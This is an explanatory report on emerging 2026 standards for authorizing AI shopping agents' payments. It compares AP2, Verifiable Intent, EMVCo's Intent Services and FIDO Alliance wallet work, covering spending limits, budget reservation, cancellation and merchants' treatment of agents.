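Authority can change after a signature. A finance director may sign a payment under a delegation that the company has since amended. A supplier's bank account may change after somebody approved the invoice. Two requests may each be checked against the same remaining budget and both proceed. In all three cases the signatures are genuine, and the problem predates AI agents. Agents make the problem more urgent because they can act long after anyone last looked at the instruction.

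In the proposed system, an agent can suggest a payment but never holds the power to complete it. A separate service does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the exact payment, including the payer, payee, amount, currency and fees.
2. It checks whether the person who delegated the task still has authority, and whether the payment is within what they delegated.
3. It reserves the amount from the budget, so that a simultaneous request cannot use the same money.
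4. It issues a credential for this one payment, which expires quickly and works only once.

If a payment exceeds the delegated limits, for example by going to a new payee, a person must approve its exact hash with a biometric check.

This would fix two weaknesses of AP2 version 0.2. The reservation and the one-time credential would enforce single use outside the agent. A user who found a coat in a local shop on Wednesday could also withdraw the authority, and the agent's purchase on Thursday would fail. With AP2, the open mandate stays valid until it expires, and the user has to rely on the agent to stop.

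If a false product claim led the agent to choose a 290-euro coat, the design would not stop the purchase, since it is within the delegated limits and needs no further approval. The paper relies on an illustrative scenario, not an experiment, so the cost and reliability of the extra service are unknown. The service also needs up-to-date information before every payment. Blackburn and colleagues allow a recently stored answer for low-risk payments and require a live check for high-risk ones. A coat would probably count as low-risk, so a cancellation might not take effect until the stored answer expired.

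## August to December 2026: other agent standards and FIDO's progress

In April the FIDO Alliance said it was liaising with other standards bodies "to ensure harmony amongst agentic commerce initiatives". More initiatives followed over the rest of the year. EMVCo drafted a framework for card payments by agents, Visa and Mastercard began working with Ant International to connect their protocols, and Meta announced a sign-in protocol with several partners.

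### August: the European wallet

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app that lets people store official credentials, such as proof of identity, and show them to businesses. On 5 August, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* described the wallet as a foundation that both the FIDO Alliance and the WE BUILD Consortium, a European group working on digital wallets, want to build on.

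The article joined two separate statements. WE BUILD had published a policy paper urging Europe to create a trusted identity layer for agents, with the European wallet as a base. It expects billions of agents to operate across borders by 2030. Shikiar had spoken to Dock about digital wallets in general, and mainly wanted wallets everywhere to work in the same way. He also named India, Japan, Singapore and Australia as countries building strong identity systems.

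The wallet could still help with a practical problem for AP2: few people have a credential for signing their own limits. A government-backed wallet could reach many of them. In the concert ticket example, the wallet could show the user the 200-euro limit on Monday and sign it once they approve.

Proof of identity would not be enough for this, because it doesn't show that the person may use a particular card. EMVCo has been working on that part, and in June it published a draft schema for a Digital Payment Credential (EMVCo, 2026), which lists the fields that a card credential in a wallet should contain. It took public comments until 23 July. Biometric Update's *EMVCo proposes global schema for verifiable digital payment credentials* names the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD among EMVCo's partners. If banks issued such credentials widely, they could also serve as the first layer of Verifiable Intent,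 which links a person to a card and a device.

The FIDO Alliance's own work on wallets dates from December 2025. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance broadens scope with new digital credentials work deployments* described three parts: certifying wallets, developing specifications, and helping businesses accept credentials. In the article, Shikiar said the main product would be a certification programme, and that "what we're aiming to do here is not create specifications." The programme would check that a wallet correctly implements formats and protocols from bodies such as ISO and the OpenID Foundation.

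The FIDO Alliance's August leaflet, *Accelerating Digital Identity & Payments at Scale* (2026), nevertheless lists specification development as one of the tasks. This work includes credential schemes for payments, in collaboration with EMVCo, and protocols for issuing and presenting credentials. The leaflet describes these protocols as complementing existing ones, so Shikiar probably meant that the Alliance does not want to replace what other bodies have written.

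In August the Alliance was still designing the certification programme and asking for feedback. It also wanted advice on "scalable verifier authentication", a way for wallets to check who is requesting a credential. Without that check, a fake ticket site could request the user's identity details and the wallet might send them. Passkeys avoid a similar problem because the browser checks the site's address.

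### September: EMVCo's shared record of the user's limits

EMVCo is owned by six card networks: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. On 1 September EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for card payments by agents and invited comments until the end of the month. EMVCo's document list also shows an earlier members-only draft, dated 22 July and titled "Agentic Payments Specification – Technical Framework". The public draft is instead titled "Agentic Payments – Framework for Specifications", which fits EMVCo's description of it as a foundation for possible later specifications.

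The framework is mainly about instructions that last longer than one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases, at $70 each, are within the limit. A fourth may exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

A signature can't reveal this. The signed limit of 300 dollars is the same on the first day of the month and the last, and contains no record of what the agent has spent since. Nor does it change if the user changes their mind. EMVCo therefore proposes Intent Services, a shared layer in which authorized companies can register, reference, retrieve and manage what a consumer has allowed. For the groceries, it might work like this:

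1. The user approves the monthly limit. A participating company registers it, along with its start date and status.
2. The agent buys groceries for 70 dollars. The payment carries a reference to the registered limit.
3. The issuer uses the reference to retrieve the record. It learns that the permission is active and that the agent has spent nothing so far, and it approves the payment.
4. The service updates the total. After three such purchases, the total is 210 dollars.
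5. The agent tries to spend 95 dollars. The issuer sees that this would bring the total to 305 dollars, and declines.

With $B$ for the monthly budget, $s$ for the amount already spent, $r$ for payments still in progress and $x$ for the new payment, the issuer should approve only if the permission is active and

$$s + r + x \le B$$

The term $r$ reserves money for payments in progress, so that two simultaneous purchases cannot both use the last of the budget.

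According to Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments*, a shared record would show companies what the consumer authorized, whether the authorization is still valid, and how much of it the agent has used. EMVCo may later add a "Know Your Agent" function to identify the agent and a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment. AP2 version 0.1 already required its payment mandate to disclose an agent's involvement. A marker in ordinary card messages could give the same information to issuers that do not support AP2.

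The shared record could also provide a standard way to cancel a permission, which AP2 lacks. If the user could mark the registered permission as "cancelled", the issuer would decline the purchase even if the agent did not cooperate.

### Changing limits and relative limits

In Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), a customer asks an agent to keep ordering dog food for no more than 80 dollars a month. The customer might later change or withdraw that instruction. In a dispute, the companies would have to establish what the agent was allowed to do when it made the purchase.

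So the service needs to keep a dated history of the limit. Suppose the agent spends 90 dollars on 5 October and the customer raises the limit to 100 dollars on 10 October. An issuer that checks only the current limit would conclude that the agent stayed within its authority. With the dated history, the issuer can see that the agent exceeded the limit that applied on 5 October.

It is similarly unclear whether an agent can spend refunded money again. If the customer returns a 30-dollar bag of dog food, the agent may or may not have another 30 dollars to spend that month. EMVCo wants to cover "post-transaction activities", among other cases, and a shared record at least gives companies one place to apply a common rule.

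Another of the magazine's examples is harder: "Renew my software subscriptions unless the price goes up more than 10%." A verifier has to know which earlier price to use for the comparison. If it uses the price of the last renewal, a 20-dollar subscription can go up by 10% five times and cost

$$20 \times 1.1^5 \approx 32.21 \text{ dollars}$$

although no single increase broke the rule. If it uses the original price, it would reject the second increase, from 22 to 24.20 dollars. EMVCo wants participants to interpret the consumer's instructions consistently, and for this instruction they would have to agree on the starting price. A fixed maximum of 22 dollars, which AP2 can already express, would be simpler.

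### How EMVCo and the FIDO Alliance divide the work

EMVCo describes Intent Services as a complement to cryptographic methods "such as Verifiable Intent", and it names the FIDO Alliance as one of its partners.

| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Intent Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To create and share the user's limits and the agent's purchase | To prove who signed them | To keep track of the limits over time |
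| Where the information is | In mandates that the agent holds | In signed records that the agent holds | In a shared service that companies can query |
| After the purchase | Receipts show the result | The records serve as evidence | The total and the status change |
| Responsible body | FIDO Alliance | FIDO Alliance | EMVCo |
| State in autumn 2026 | Version 0.2 | Version 0.1 | Draft framework |

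The boundary is less clear for the limits themselves. EMVCo's draft contains data fields for registering what a consumer allowed, but the two FIDO texts, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, already have fields for much of this, under differing names. If EMVCo chooses a third set of names, some company will have to translate the signed limit into a registered one, and a mistake could change the limit. The safest approach would be to store a hash of the signed mandate with the registered limit, so that an issuer can check one against the other.

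A shared service also brings back some of the dependence on other companies' records that, according to Kaushik, Verifiable Intent was meant to remove. With Intent Services, the bank has to trust the service's running total and get an answer within the few seconds a card payment takes. But the total has to be kept somewhere, and a service with common rules is a better place for it than the agent's own records.

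Privacy will depend on who can retrieve which parts of the user's instructions. A service that stored the complete instructions would hold the shopping list and the spending limit together, while Verifiable Intent keeps them apart. EMVCo says only authorized companies would have access. That restriction is necessary, but giving each company only the part it needs would be better.

EMVCo's work covers only cards. Suppose an agent with a 300-dollar grocery budget spends 200 dollars by card and 150 by bank transfer. It has overspent by 50 dollars, but a service for card payments would record only the 200 and report that 100 was left. AP2 allows other means of payment, so the FIDO group will need a way to track budgets across payment methods.

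The FIDO Alliance and EMVCo have a good chance of avoiding outright contradictions, because Visa and Mastercard chair FIDO's payments group and co-own EMVCo. Agreement may still take a long time. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the payments consultant Eric Grover welcomed the draft but called consensus among competing networks and outside bodies "notoriously slow and highly political". Cliff Gray, founder of Lakeland Scientific, was more worried about the idea of letting software spend people's money and hoped EMVCo would be very cautious.

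Many consumers seem to share Gray's reluctance. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites PYMNTS research in which 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments. A record that users could check and cancel might reassure some of those who wouldn't let an agent authorize payments, although the figures don't show their reasons.

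No company has to adopt Intent Services, and the draft creates no new duties for merchants. But card payments around the world already use EMVCo's other specifications, so issuers have reason to take its plans seriously. EMVCo also says the framework could lead to changes in 3-D Secure, the existing procedure for checking a cardholder online. Banks may find those changes easier to adopt than Intent Services because they already use 3-D Secure.

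### Connecting the existing protocols

Ten days after EMVCo's announcement, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three companies wanted to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces. Ant International is a payments company based in Singapore.

Companies can keep their own protocols and connect them through software or common rules instead of writing one standard. This could help merchants sooner, since competitors wouldn't have to agree on a single text first, but it could also reduce the pressure to agree on one later.

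How much a connection between protocols preserves depends on what each protocol can express. If a mandate lets an agent spend up to 200 euros on concert tickets and the receiving protocol has no field for a limit, the connection must either refuse the purchase or drop the limit. For example, a shop that received only the signature from Visa's original Trusted Agent Protocol would recognize the agent but not learn how much it could spend. Connections should follow Verifiable Intent's rule that a verifier must reject limits it does not recognize, even if some purchases fail as a result.

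The work is useful to the FIDO Alliance if it shows which fields the protocols share, because the payments group has to work that out too. It is less useful if Visa and Mastercard decide that a private connection is good enough.

### October: refusing an agent that identifies itself

Muse, Meta's AI agent, spread quickly in autumn 2026. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) repeats figures from Meta's October earnings call: 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and the average purchase was above 200 dollars. These figures don't show how many people bought anything, but an app so widely downloaded gives many shops a reason to decide how to treat agents.

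A few weeks after Amazon decided to block Muse, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol with Walmart and Stripe. The protocol is for personal agents that sign in at businesses, so it partly overlaps with the work of the FIDO Alliance's Agentic Authentication group. Amazon, which supplies a vice-chair of the FIDO group, was not one of the four companies.

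A service can refuse to deal with an agent even when it knows exactly who the user is, which agent is acting and what the user allowed. A shop may have commercial reasons to refuse. An agent does not spend time looking at advertisements, it can compare prices elsewhere in seconds, and the company behind it learns what the shop's customers buy.

This creates a problem for any standard under which agents identify themselves. A shop can easily block an agent that signs its requests with a registered key, but has more difficulty spotting one that works through the user's own browser session. If agents that identify themselves are the first to lose access, developers have a reason to hide theirs, and shops must again guess which visitors are people.

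A shop can give an agent partial access. For example, it could use the tag in Visa's protocol to let an agent read product pages while asking the customer to complete the order. FIDO's sign-in group could define similar levels of access for accounts. A pharmacy might let an unfamiliar agent check opening hours and stock, but require the user to handle anything involving their medical history.

Technical standards can also make accepting agents more attractive to merchants, for example if a signed limit helps them win payment disputes. This argument is stronger for a small shop that agents could send new customers to than for a very large one that customers will visit anyway.

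### Shikiar's three requirements

Shikiar set out the Alliance's case again on 18 September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). The article accepts that agents are already making purchases and argues that businesses hesitate when the stakes are high. It names three requirements:

- Every agent needs a lasting identity that proves what it is and who deployed it.
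- Every transaction needs limits set by the person for whom the agent acts.
- Every action must be traceable to a real person, who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

The first requirement gives more weight to the agent than Shikiar did in the Dock interview, where he stressed the identity of the person behind it. A shop that can trace a purchase to a person may not care which software made it, unless that software is faulty and about to place many more orders.

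The Alliance's two starting texts meet the second requirement well and the others only partly. A mandate doesn't reveal who built the agent, AP2 lets the agent company sign in the user's place, and users still lack a standard way to cancel.

Shikiar overstates the risk in writing that, if any one of the three is weak, the whole chain of trust collapses when a transaction goes wrong. A user who cannot cancel a mandate for 100-dollar shoes still cannot lose more than 100 dollars under it, provided verifiers enforce the limit and single use. But the concern makes cancellation a sensible priority for the payments group, and EMVCo's shared record is one way to provide it.

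The article compares the situation with early online shopping, which grew once browsers could encrypt connections and display a padlock. The comparison supports the case for a shared standard, since no retailer could have created the padlock alone. It also suggests how people may misunderstand such a standard. The padlock protects the connection to a shop even if the shop is dishonest. Similarly, a valid mandate proves what someone signed, but not that the agent chose well.

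### Authenticate 2026 and the wallet documents

The FIDO Alliance held its Authenticate 2026 conference in California, as Mayhew (2026) announced in *Authenticate 2026*. The programme covered passkeys on the first day, digital credentials on the second and agents on the third. The FIDO Alliance called the last day the conference's "busiest day yet for agentic AI" in its post "Trusting the transaction in the agentic economy".

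Biometric Update reported that speakers from Consult Hyperion, Prove, NIST and iProov wanted agents to be backed by traceable evidence. They named tools including biometric binding, which ties a credential to a person's face or fingerprint, and liveness checks, which confirm that a living person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. These tools help to catch an impostor who tries to enrol or approve a purchase. Prove and iProov sell identity checks, so they have a commercial interest in promoting them.

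The FIDO Alliance's most concrete output was a set of working documents for digital wallets, which it made public while starting a forum for the industry to comment on them. It normally develops its texts among members, so outsiders are seeing these unusually early. The documents could eventually help agents by making it easier to sign limits with a trusted credential, but they are not specifications for agents.

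### No public drafts for agents

As of 6 December 2026, neither the Agentic Authentication group nor the Payments group appeared to have published a draft specification. More than seven months after the April announcement, developers who wanted to build on the Alliance's agent work still had only the two texts that Google and Mastercard had contributed.

The groups may have made more progress than this suggests, because a working draft normally circulates only among members. Seven months is also short compared with the three years or so that FIDO2 took. But agents are already shopping, and the longer a public draft takes, the more time companies have to commit to their own protocols. Even after a standard exists, businesses can be slow to adopt it. According to Biometric Update, data from the FIDO Alliance and HID, an identity products maker that has since joined the Alliance's board, show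 that 93% of organizations are at some stage of adopting passkeys but only 13% use them at scale.

The Alliance's rules require a 90-day review period for a standard, after which the board can take up to 45 days to vote. If neither group had started the review period by 6 December, the first FIDO standard for agents could not be ready before March 2027.
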